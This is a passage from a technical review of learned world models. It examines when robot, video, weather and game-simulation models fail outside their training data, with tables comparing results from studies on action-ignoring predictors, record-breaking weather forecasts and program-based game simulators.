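The Avoid-T results weaken the idea that expert data make models ignore actions. The true-state predictors learned from the same one-sided behavior and still succeeded almost every time, so the bias in the data wasn't enough to cause the failure. The image models also had to interpret unfamiliar pictures, and earlier tests had shown that such models can misjudge velocities from pixels. SMWM, which stayed at 85% on Avoid-T, has much the same architecture as LeWM but also learns to infer which action led from one latent vector to the next. That extra objective may have helped, though the two models also differ in how many past images they receive. On Stack-T, SMWM did worse than LeWM despite the extra objective.

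Prediction errors also grew most in the contact-rich tasks, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the predictors were given the true state. On Stack-T, the error five environment steps ahead was 70 to 476 times the error on Push-T. In the contact-free variants, errors mostly stayed near or below the base error. Cube-Hop was an exception, where the errors of two predictors given the true state rose 14-fold and 30-fold, and by 25 steps ahead had risen 32-fold and 181-fold.

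These ratios can mislead, because a given final error produces a larger ratio for a model that was more accurate on the base task. On Cube-Diagonal, the error rose about 940-fold and 1,030-fold for two true-state predictors and fell by 42% for the third, which had been roughly a thousand times less accurate on the base task. Multiplying each base error by its ratio gives about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, so all three had similar errors on Cube-Diagonal.

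The success rates have a similar weakness. No model was trained on the variants, so we can't tell how much of the fall on Extract-Peg comes from unfamiliar combinations rather than a harder task. Even on the original Cube task, the true-state predictors did worse than several image models, possibly because their planner tried to match every number in the state, including the gripper's velocity and the cube's orientation, both of which the success criterion ignored.

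### When a gap is harmless

Suppose the block on the track is at a different position b in each recording. The expert still always heads for it, so the rule x − sign(x − b), which ignores the action, still fits perfectly. But the data now include steps in both directions from x = 5, because the block is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The true rule depends only on x and u, and the data cover every combination of those two. The missing combinations all involve b, which doesn't affect where the robot goes until it touches the block.

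Nam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, and the model has learned that dependence correctly, the data need to cover only combinations of those inputs, not of the whole state. They conclude that covering every combination is "neither realistic nor necessary". Contact makes the condition harder to meet, because the block's movement depends jointly on where the robot touches it, the direction of the push and the block's angle. Expert data alone also don't guarantee that the model learns the right dependence.

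### Finding the gaps and filling them

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) put much more weight on data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and sorted its failures into three kinds. In the first, the model misread the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training. In the second, it ignored the action. In the third, its rollout drifted into impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play.

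They mapped how often each position appeared in the training data for four tasks to show that low coverage caused the model's errors. The errors were concentrated at positions that rarely appeared, especially near the edges. For all 200 tasks, they relied on three indirect signals from the model itself. The first, the round-trip residual, is the distance between a predicted latent vector and the vector produced by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The second is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise, and the third is how much a prediction changes during the last steps of generating it. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene.

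All three signals correlated with rollout quality on held-out data, at about 0.80 in magnitude. The next table shows how well they identified the tasks the model failed. A score of 1 means every failed task ranked above every other task, and 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Shift during generation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
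| Variation between random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The number of frames is nearly useless, which makes sense if a thousand similar frames add little. Motion alone is almost as good as the three signals at identifying diverging rollouts. Hansen and Wang call a rollout divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame, and that baseline is hard to beat when little moves. So the signals may partly be detecting stillness. Nearest-neighbor distance, the most direct measure of coverage in the table apart from the frame count, does much worse on divergence. The evidence that coverage matters is good, but it doesn't fully support the study's claim that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue."

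The stronger evidence comes from adding data. Hansen and Wang used several methods to collect 50 trajectories for each of ten new tasks, then trained the model further on each set. In the "curiosity" version, a planner searched for actions with a high predicted round-trip residual and carried them out in the simulator. This makes model exploitation useful, because searching for the model's weak spots produces data that can correct them.

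The table gives rollout quality in decibels relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame. A gain of 10 decibels means about a tenth of the baseline's squared error. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| New data | Rollout quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
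| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Fifty new trajectories from any source removed most of the visual error. Data from an idle robot improved the rollouts by 13 decibels but made planning worse than it was with no new data. The scores are noisy because each task had only three test episodes, but more accurate images clearly didn't guarantee better planning.

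Much of the original problem was in perception. When the researchers retrained only the part that predicts the next latent vector and left the image encoder and decoder unchanged, random-action data raised rollout quality only from −12.5 to −11.3. An encoder and decoder trained elsewhere on far more video could already reconstruct the new scenes well.

Both studies find that models fail where combinations of states and actions are missing from the data, and that a model's predictions can then stop depending on the actions. Hansen and Wang propose finding and filling the gaps, while Nam and colleagues want models that learn reusable effects and therefore don't need every gap filled. The contact-free results show that some gaps are harmless, which counts against treating low coverage as a fault in itself. For contact, Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model would succeed, but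 have no model that meets it. Hansen and Wang have a procedure that works, at least in simulators where collecting 50 more trajectories is easy and safe. Nobody has yet tried 50 trajectories of Stack-T on the *AnyGoal* models, which would be an obvious way to compare the two approaches.

### Video models and physical laws

Large video generators train on far broader data than any robot laboratory could collect. In a 2024 paper, Kang, Yue and colleagues used physical laws to examine how far video generation is from a world model. The survey *World Models* concludes that current video models reproduce regularities, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, without enforcing the laws behind them.

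The results can still look convincing. According to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), Google's Veo 3 can generate a video of a basketball bouncing down stairs with motion consistent with gravity and momentum. But *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model that generates a video of a falling apple may have captured the dynamics or may simply have followed a text prompt that mentioned the fall.

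Checks for physical plausibility don't establish whether a video shows what would actually happen, which is what someone testing a robot needs to know. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, for example that objects don't pass through each other and don't float. A video of a gripper lifting a cup and a video of it narrowly missing the cup could both earn five points.

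### Testing robot policies in generated video

A robot's policy can be tested inside a video model. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and this repeats until the task ends. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained Veo 2 further on robot data and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

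They also edited the starting images to add a colored cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then built the same scenes in reality. The model correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce their best policy's success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. It also showed one reason unfamiliar objects caused trouble, with the robot reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

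In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models from a public competition had the opposite bias, often predicting success where the real robot failed. The researchers attribute this to rollouts that look plausible but don't penalize poor actions. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, predicted success rates closer to the real robot's.

Ma and colleagues found that the way a model received its actions greatly affected how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A small video model without action input scored 0.158 on this measure. Feeding in the actions through cross-attention, which many video models use for text prompts, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movement as a map aligned with the image and supplying it alongside the image data raised it to 0.353. So a model can have an action input and make little use of it, even without the one-sided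 expert data of the track example.

Common measures of video quality can miss this. Ma and colleagues had people judge whether generated rollouts ended in the same success or failure as the real ones and how realistic they looked. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to get lower scores from these people (a correlation of −0.45), because a completely still video has a perfectly steady background but ignores every action. Scores from an automatic judge of the physical contact between robot and object were only weakly correlated with the human scores (−0.11).

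Contact remains difficult for the DeepMind system too. In one of its videos, a new object spontaneously appears while the gripper is handling another. Its rollouts last only eight seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up. Ma and colleagues ran rollouts of 40 seconds and found that general video models lost track of objects and viewpoints. A memory that always retained the first frame reduced this drift.

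Since the two studies found opposite biases, no standard correction will turn a predicted success rate into a real one. Even predictions that correlate perfectly with real success rates can be far too low, as when three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and a model predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. Those predictions are good enough for choosing among the three policies, but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to use. If developers choose the best of hundreds of policies by their scores in the model, they will tend to favor policies the model overrates, just as a planner tends to favor actions it overrates.

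Using a video model to search for failures is safer, because researchers can confirm them on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards, in which a policy touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and, in one case, closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The policy behaved the same way when they rebuilt the scenes with props. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary trial, but a hazard that the video model fails to reproduce will go unnoticed.

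## Weather forecasts and unprecedented extremes

If learned dynamics models work outside their training data anywhere, weather forecasting is a likely place. Forecasters have decades of past weather to train on and physical simulations good enough to show what a learned model gets wrong. They can also score every forecast within days, because stations and satellites measure the atmosphere all day, whereas someone who tests a robot in a video model has to rebuild the scene to find out whether the model was right.

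### From past weather to a forecast

Most learned forecasters train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines observations with a physical model that fills the gaps between measurements, so the training data include an estimate of much of the state that would otherwise be hidden.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. It represents the atmosphere with 84 variables, such as temperatures and winds at different heights, at each of about a million points, for a total of roughly 87 million numbers. It predicts the state six hours ahead from the two most recent states, and a rollout of 60 steps gives a 15-day forecast. Weather services start a new forecast from new measurements at least twice a day, so errors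 build up for at most the 15 days of a single forecast.

A physical simulation calculates the same changes from the equations of atmospheric motion. On ordinary days, the best learned models are now more accurate than these simulations. In tests on weather from 2023, WeatherNext Cyclones beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions, on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its five-day forecasts of cyclone positions were off by 230 kilometers on average, compared with 370 for the ensemble's.

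The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Before Hurricane Isaias struck in October 2026, conventional models first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. A month earlier, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) had reported that the model's track forecasts for the season were more accurate than the Center's own.

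Learned forecasters still depend on physical models. They usually take their starting state from a physical modeling system, and the ERA5 data used to train them comes from one too. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that if physical modeling deteriorated, the training data and starting conditions would too.

### Blurred peaks

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are learned models that each give a single forecast. Such models are usually trained to minimize squared error, so they tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which for weather is often blurry. If 40 millimeters of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chance, the average is 20 millimeters for each, an amount neither town will get.

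A model may underpredict a record extreme because its training data contains no such event, a problem that calls for different data. It may also have trained on many such events but be unable to predict where the next will occur, which calls for a different training objective.

### Removing the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of missing data. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. To create gray swans, the researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned forecaster, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

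The researchers trained one version of the model on all the data. For another, they deleted every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centers, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a third version, they deleted the same amount of data, a quarter of the total, but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starts and tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

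The two versions with strong storms in their training data forecast the test storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version without them, pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in ERA5 go below about 970. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weaken at first and stay above 980 for five days. Even when a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted weakening. Its storm tracks and its forecasts of ordinary weather were about as good as the full version's, so checking either would not have revealed the problem.

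FourCastNet needed examples of strong tropical storms, and weaker ones weren't enough. Smoothing can't explain the difference between the versions, because only their data differed. The amount of data can't explain it either, because the third version did about as well as the first.

Two more versions were trained without the strong storms from one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. When tested in that basin, they predicted that every storm would strengthen, often to a pressure well below 970 hPa. The version without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. So FourCastNet could transfer some of what it had learned about strong storms from one ocean to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

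Transfer seems to require similar physics as well as values seen in training. Storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hectopascals, and every version trained on many of them, so a check of the global range of pressures would not have shown that anything was missing. But these storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

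A lack of physical constraints can't explain the failure. Within about 200 kilometers of a storm's center, the winds and pressures in both versions of the model violated a balance of forces that real cyclones approximately obey, yet the full version still predicted strong storms.

### Heavy rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought the Dubai area 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometers wide. The highest such average for that area in the training data was 33 millimeters. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, predicted peaks of more than 50 millimeters. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this success to similar storms in the training data that had brought at least as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The paper calls learning from such storms translocation,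 as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local ones.

To test the idea, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area dropped more than 30 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. The new rainfall forecast for Dubai peaked only slightly above 30 millimeters, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures well. Dubai's own data hadn't changed, so the rainfall forecast evidently depends on training data from storms elsewhere.

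Capping the rain provides weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment does, because it gives the model false examples as well as withholding heavy storms. In these examples, the conditions for very heavy rain produce only 30 millimeters, and even a model capable of extrapolating might learn to predict that amount.

A model can underpredict a storm even when its training data includes a stronger one. The researchers also picked five storms of the same type from 2020–2023, each with 90 to 100 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 millimeters, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60. Smoothing is a likely reason. FuXi's forecast for Dubai peaked at about 25 millimeters five days ahead but at 44 one day ahead, when there was less doubt about where the rain would fall. The storm was equally unprecedented in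 both forecasts, so novelty can't explain the difference.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a much broader test. For each grid point on land and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. The weather of 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times, counting every grid point and time separately.

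GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate across all weather than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution simulation, at most lead times. For record-breaking events, however, HRES beat both of them and Pangu-Weather at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if a soft cap kept their forecasts near the old record.

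Even a perfect forecast of the average would show part of this pattern. Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a predictable part with a standard deviation of 3 degrees and an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. The predictable part then accounts for 9/10 of the variance. On days that turn out t degrees above normal, it averages 0.9t, because the unpredictable part tends to be high on those days too. The best possible forecast equals the predictable part, so on average it is 1 degree too low when t is 10 and 1.5 degrees too low when t is 15.

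That shortfall grows linearly even though nothing limits what the forecaster can predict. If there were a hard cap, each extra degree of heat would add a full degree to the error instead of a tenth. The rate at which the errors grow is therefore better evidence of a cap than the growth itself.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing the learned models with HRES is unfair because HRES gives one possible course of the weather rather than the average. This difference explains why the learned models predict too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. In the example, a single simulation whose random part is independent of the real weather's would also average 0.9t on those days, but its squared error would be larger than that of the average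 forecast because its randomness adds to the error.

The choice of reference data explains more. As is usual, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) of forecasts two days ahead, in degrees Celsius for temperature and meters per second for wind. ERA5 determines which events count as records. The ranges cover GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

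| Weather | HRES, against ERA5 | Learned models, against ERA5 | HRES, against ECMWF analysis | Learned models, against ECMWF analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98–1.08 | 0.96 | 1.33–1.41 |
| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| All winds | 0.65 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

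For temperature, each kind of model has the smaller error when scored against the data it started from, both on ordinary days and on records. Against ERA5, errors on heat records were about 1.4 times those on all days for HRES, and between 1.4 and 1.5 times for the learned models, so heat records don't seem to be a special weakness of the learned models. Wind records do seem to be one, because HRES had the smaller error on them against both references, even though the learned models had smaller errors across all winds against ERA5.

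The choice of reference data may not fully explain the temperature results either. Zhang and colleagues also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis. HRES still did better on record-breaking events, even though the developers had trained the operational GraphCast further on ECMWF's analyses.

### Forecasting probabilities

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, who calls the three models in Zhang's test an "older generation". Newer models, such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2, generate many possible forecasts. In the example of the two towns, half of their forecasts would put 40 millimeters on one town, and the other half would put it on the other town.

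Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A 30% forecast of a record scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score for heat records was 24% lower than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower.

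Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every simulation in ECMWF's ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. When London broke its record on July 19, 2022, every ECMWF simulation from 12 hours earlier was too cool.

Much of that gap comes from the ensemble's narrow spread rather than from difficulty with new weather. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the ensemble's share of such misses to 9–16%. But the correction also made the ensemble predict records too often, and the learned models still had better Brier scores.

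These results used ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Against ERA5, the ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC, which is night over most land. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better at both times of day, by 7–10% three days ahead and by 16–19% half a day later. The station measurements are the better evidence because neither model trained directly on them.

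Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in the same year. They used a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size. Two days ahead, all four models beat the ensemble on heat and cold. Three also beat it on wind, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

The evidence is thin farther beyond the old records. The learned models' advantage on heat rose to between 55% and 62% for thresholds two local standard deviations above the record, but only 28 cases in the data were that hot, and some of them may belong to the same heat wave. The ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's. There were 203 cases of equally extreme cold, and for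 these WeatherNext 2's error in the range beyond the threshold was about half the ensemble's, so some of the improvement comes from events that happened.

A local record may also fall within the range of a global model's training data. London's heat in July 2022 was unprecedented there, but similar temperatures are common in other places the model trains on. A model that forecasts local records well may therefore be applying what it learned from other places, rather than extrapolating to extremes stronger than any in its training data.

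Forecasting probabilities helps with chance because it lets a model represent outcomes that it can't tell apart in advance. Larger ensembles also help. An event with a 1% chance appears in at least one of 50 forecasts only 39% of the time, but almost always in at least one of 1,000, the largest ensemble that Alet and colleagues describe. If the training data contain nothing like the event, however, a model can't learn its probability from them. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts from different starting conditions with each version, and none from the version trained without strong storms reached the lowest observed pressures. A few got down to 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation was breaking down.

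FourCastNet wasn't a probabilistic forecaster, so this doesn't show how one would behave. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble. It argues that, for a large enough network, how much a model underpredicts extremes depends on its training objective and data, not its architecture. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extremes from the training data.

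Probabilistic models already do well on cyclones that resemble past ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones, and the two in operational use outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Models can still struggle with a cyclone of ordinary strength if it behaves unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the older Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

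### A warmer climate

A two-day forecast in a warmer world would start from measurements that already include the warming. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which learned models' short-term skill held up fairly well under climate change. Staying in the new climate is harder. *WIND* (2026) describes a learned model that, without outside guidance, drifts back toward its training climate and underestimates an extreme event. FourCastNet similarly underestimated the strength of storms that were stronger than any in its training data.

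*WIND* prevented the drift by holding the global average temperature at a higher level while the model calculated the local weather. This method is useful for exploring what a heat wave or storm might look like in a warmer world, but it can't show how much the world will warm, because the amount of warming is an input.

Hybrid models can also fail in unfamiliar climates, although they should have an advantage because the equations for large-scale air movement hold in any climate. NeuralGCM, for example, solves those equations and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Kochkov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Nature* in 2024, reported that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The network learned from past weather, and the equations don't determine how clouds will behave in air warmer than any in the data.

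Climate projection also lacks most of the conditions that help learned models forecast weather. A projection for 2080 can't restart from new measurements every few hours, and nobody can check it against observations for more than fifty years.

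## Games, business software and economies with explicit rules

The equations in NeuralGCM hold in any climate because the physics of moving air doesn't change. Video games and business software also follow written rules, and economists try to write down the rules behind people's decisions. A model that contains the true rules should work even in situations missing from its training data. The hard part is getting those rules, whether by inferring them from recordings, drawing on a language model's general knowledge or reading them in the system itself.

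### Hundreds of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) built models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, each from less than a minute of recorded play. Pong is a simple form of table tennis, and in Montezuma's Revenge the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. A language model receives short stretches of the recording and writes hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one regularity. For example, one program might set the player's horizontal velocity to −2 when the player is on a platform and the action is "left".

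Each program gives a definite answer, which PoE-World turns into a probability distribution with a peak at that answer and a little probability everywhere else. It then multiplies the distributions together, raising each to the power of a weight θ:

p(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. The "left" program gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and has a weight of 1. A second program, with a weight of 2, predicts that the player stops at a wall. Away from walls it has no answer, so it gives all three values the same probability. That has no effect on the result, and −2 keeps its 80%. At a wall, the second program gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the products are

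0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001

Dividing by their total gives 11%, 88% and 1%. The values −2 and 0 would get 47% each if both weights were 1, so conflicting programs can also represent an event with two likely outcomes.

PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded moves most probable and deletes programs with very small weights, which removes many of the language model's wrong guesses. An earlier method, WorldCoder, writes one program for the whole game, and its version of Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly and fire bullets. The programs in PoE-World also receive the whole history of the game, so one of them can calculate a hidden quantity, such as how long the player has been falling, without the others changing.

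Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the models on altered versions of two games without recording new demonstrations. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the altered level of Montezuma's Revenge had more skulls and ladders. An agent that planned with PoE-World lost ordinary Pong by an average of 12.3 points and the altered version by 13.7, while random play lost by about 20. The agent also reached the key in both versions of Montezuma's Revenge. None of the other methods did, including a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trained for 20 million steps. However, that algorithm won ordinary Pong by 17 points.

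The new level seems to have been no harder to predict than the old one. PoE-World correctly predicted 93% of the attributes of moving objects in the original demonstration, 76% during random play on the same level and 83% during random play on the new one. A rule about touching a skull applies wherever the skull is, so the model could handle familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations, where many of the robot models failed. But the rules were the same on every level, so this did not test whether the model could handle changed rules, such as a slippery floor or a harmless skull.

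Other programs act as hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player sinking into the ground. With them, the planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts on the old level and 4 of 9 on the new one. Without them, it reached the key in 2 of 9 attempts on each level. The constraints hardly changed the accuracy of one-step predictions. Nine attempts are too few to be sure that the constraints help, but it makes sense that an impossible state would harm a rollout more than a single prediction.

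PoE-World needs a list of the objects on the screen to learn from, rather than pixels. The researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Learning the rules in one life

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes OneLife, a method that learns from a single episode of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model explores the game with only general hints about the genre. It then writes a law for each recorded change, with a precondition that determines when the law applies and an effect on a small part of the state.

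OneLife combines the laws with the same kind of weighted product as PoE-World, but leaves out any law whose precondition isn't met. A weight can correct a law that favors the right outcome too strongly. Suppose a zombie can step toward the player or away. A law gives a 90% chance that it approaches, or odds of 9 to 1, but zombies in the recording approach only 60% of the time, or 1.5 to 1. A weight of θ changes the law's odds to 9^θ to 1, so a weight of about 0.18 matches the recording.

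Khan and colleagues tested the fitted models by mixing the true next state with altered states that break the game's rules, such as one in which the player makes a tool without the materials. Each model had to rank the 7 to 11 candidates by probability. A perfect model would always rank the true state first, however random the game is, because all the false states are illegal.

| Method | True state ranked first |
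|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting | 13.0% |
| OneLife's laws, OneLife's fitting | 18.7% |

OneLife beat PoE-World's fitting method in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked an illegal state first more than 80% of the time. Fitting the weights also didn't improve the states it generated, which needed an average of 8.8 edits to match the true state with fitted weights and 8.5 without.

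Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World's predictions become noisy because irrelevant programs contribute uniform distributions. That can't be the full explanation, because an exactly uniform distribution cancels out, as it did away from the wall, and doesn't affect how the weights are fitted. Some programs probably make confident predictions when they should make none, which an explicit precondition would prevent.

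The researchers rebuilt Crafter so that the model receives the game's complete state. The method writes laws to explain changes that occurred in the episode, so if the player never finds iron, it has no evidence about what iron does.

### A single program and random events

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of one program per game. The system picks out the most informative moments in a recording, such as collisions and disappearances, and a language model turns them into a playable simulator. The model also receives a "skill file" that describes the objects and actions and, for Montezuma's Revenge, gives the walls' coordinates.

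To score a simulator, the researchers held down one button for 8 or 16 frames, depending on the game, and checked whether the player ended at exactly the right pixel. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the action recorded at each point. The "replay" figures use the recordings used to build the program, and the "random" figures use a separate session of random play.

| Game | PoE-World, replay | PoE-World, random | Mind-Studio, replay | Mind-Studio, random |
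|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 65% | 23% | 67% | 16% |
| Assault | 100% | 33% | 100% | 98% |
| Skiing | 97% | 66% | 100% | 69% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 42% | 5% | 51% | 16% |

Except for Mind-Studio on Assault, both methods lost much of their accuracy when the play changed, even though the games and their rules stayed the same. Evidently, a world model written as code won't necessarily generalize if its programmer has seen only part of the game.

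Dong and colleagues' main result comes from planning in Montezuma's Revenge, where Mind-Studio raised the accuracy of predictions for the agent's chosen actions from 0.3% to 48.7%. Yet the agent completed five of eight subgoals with either model, and also when the real game supplied the previews, so the language model choosing the moves was probably what limited it. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose the moves instead, the agent completed all eight subgoals using the real game but only five using Mind-Studio, even though 66% of the predictions for its chosen actions were correct.

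Across the four games, Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of models that differed in accuracy. The more accurate model did better in 16 pairs, tied in 28 and did worse in 12. They report the first two groups together, as 44 pairs in which the more accurate model did at least as well. They give two reasons for the weak link between accuracy and results. Small position errors build up over the frames, and the program is deterministic, so it can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random.

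### When random quantities depend on each other

PoE-World and OneLife can represent random events, but they treat each attribute as independent of the others, given the past. Suppose a coffee shop is equally likely to have 20 or 100 customers tomorrow, and each buys one cup. A model that draws the number of customers and the number of cups separately forecasts each correctly, but half of its simulated days are impossible because either 20 customers buy 100 cups or 100 customers buy 20.

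*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) splits its model of a business into two parts. Code written by a language model handles the deterministic effects, such as paying for a new oven. The random quantities form a graph with arrows from causes to effects, for example from customer satisfaction to the number of customers. A neural network predicts each quantity's distribution from its causes in the graph, the previous day and the action. The language model proposes several graphs, and a search then alters them to fit the data, favoring changes that the language model rates as plausible.

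The first test simulated a coffee shop over 50 days and compared CASSANDRA with three versions that handled the random quantities differently. The errors in the table are typical errors (RMSE) on recorded data.

| Random quantities | Final budget | Error, money | Error, customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 9,951 | 128.8 | 32.6 |
| Independent | 4,853 | 126.1 | 37.0 |
| Graph found without the language model | 1,670 | 127.3 | 31.3 |
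| Chain in random order | 988 | 133.2 | 30.3 |

The random chain had the lowest error in predicting customers but earned the least money, probably because the recordings came from a simple agent and the planner tries actions that this agent rarely took. Satisfaction and customer numbers rise together in the shop. A model in which customers cause satisfaction can fit that pattern, but it may predict no extra customers if the owner makes the shop more pleasant.

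In a theme-park simulator, CASSANDRA trained on seven park layouts and then managed parks with three new layouts. As in the Atari tests, the rules stayed the same. CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in 95% of runs, compared with 47% for the random chain and 29% for the model with independent quantities. The three models again had nearly identical prediction errors.

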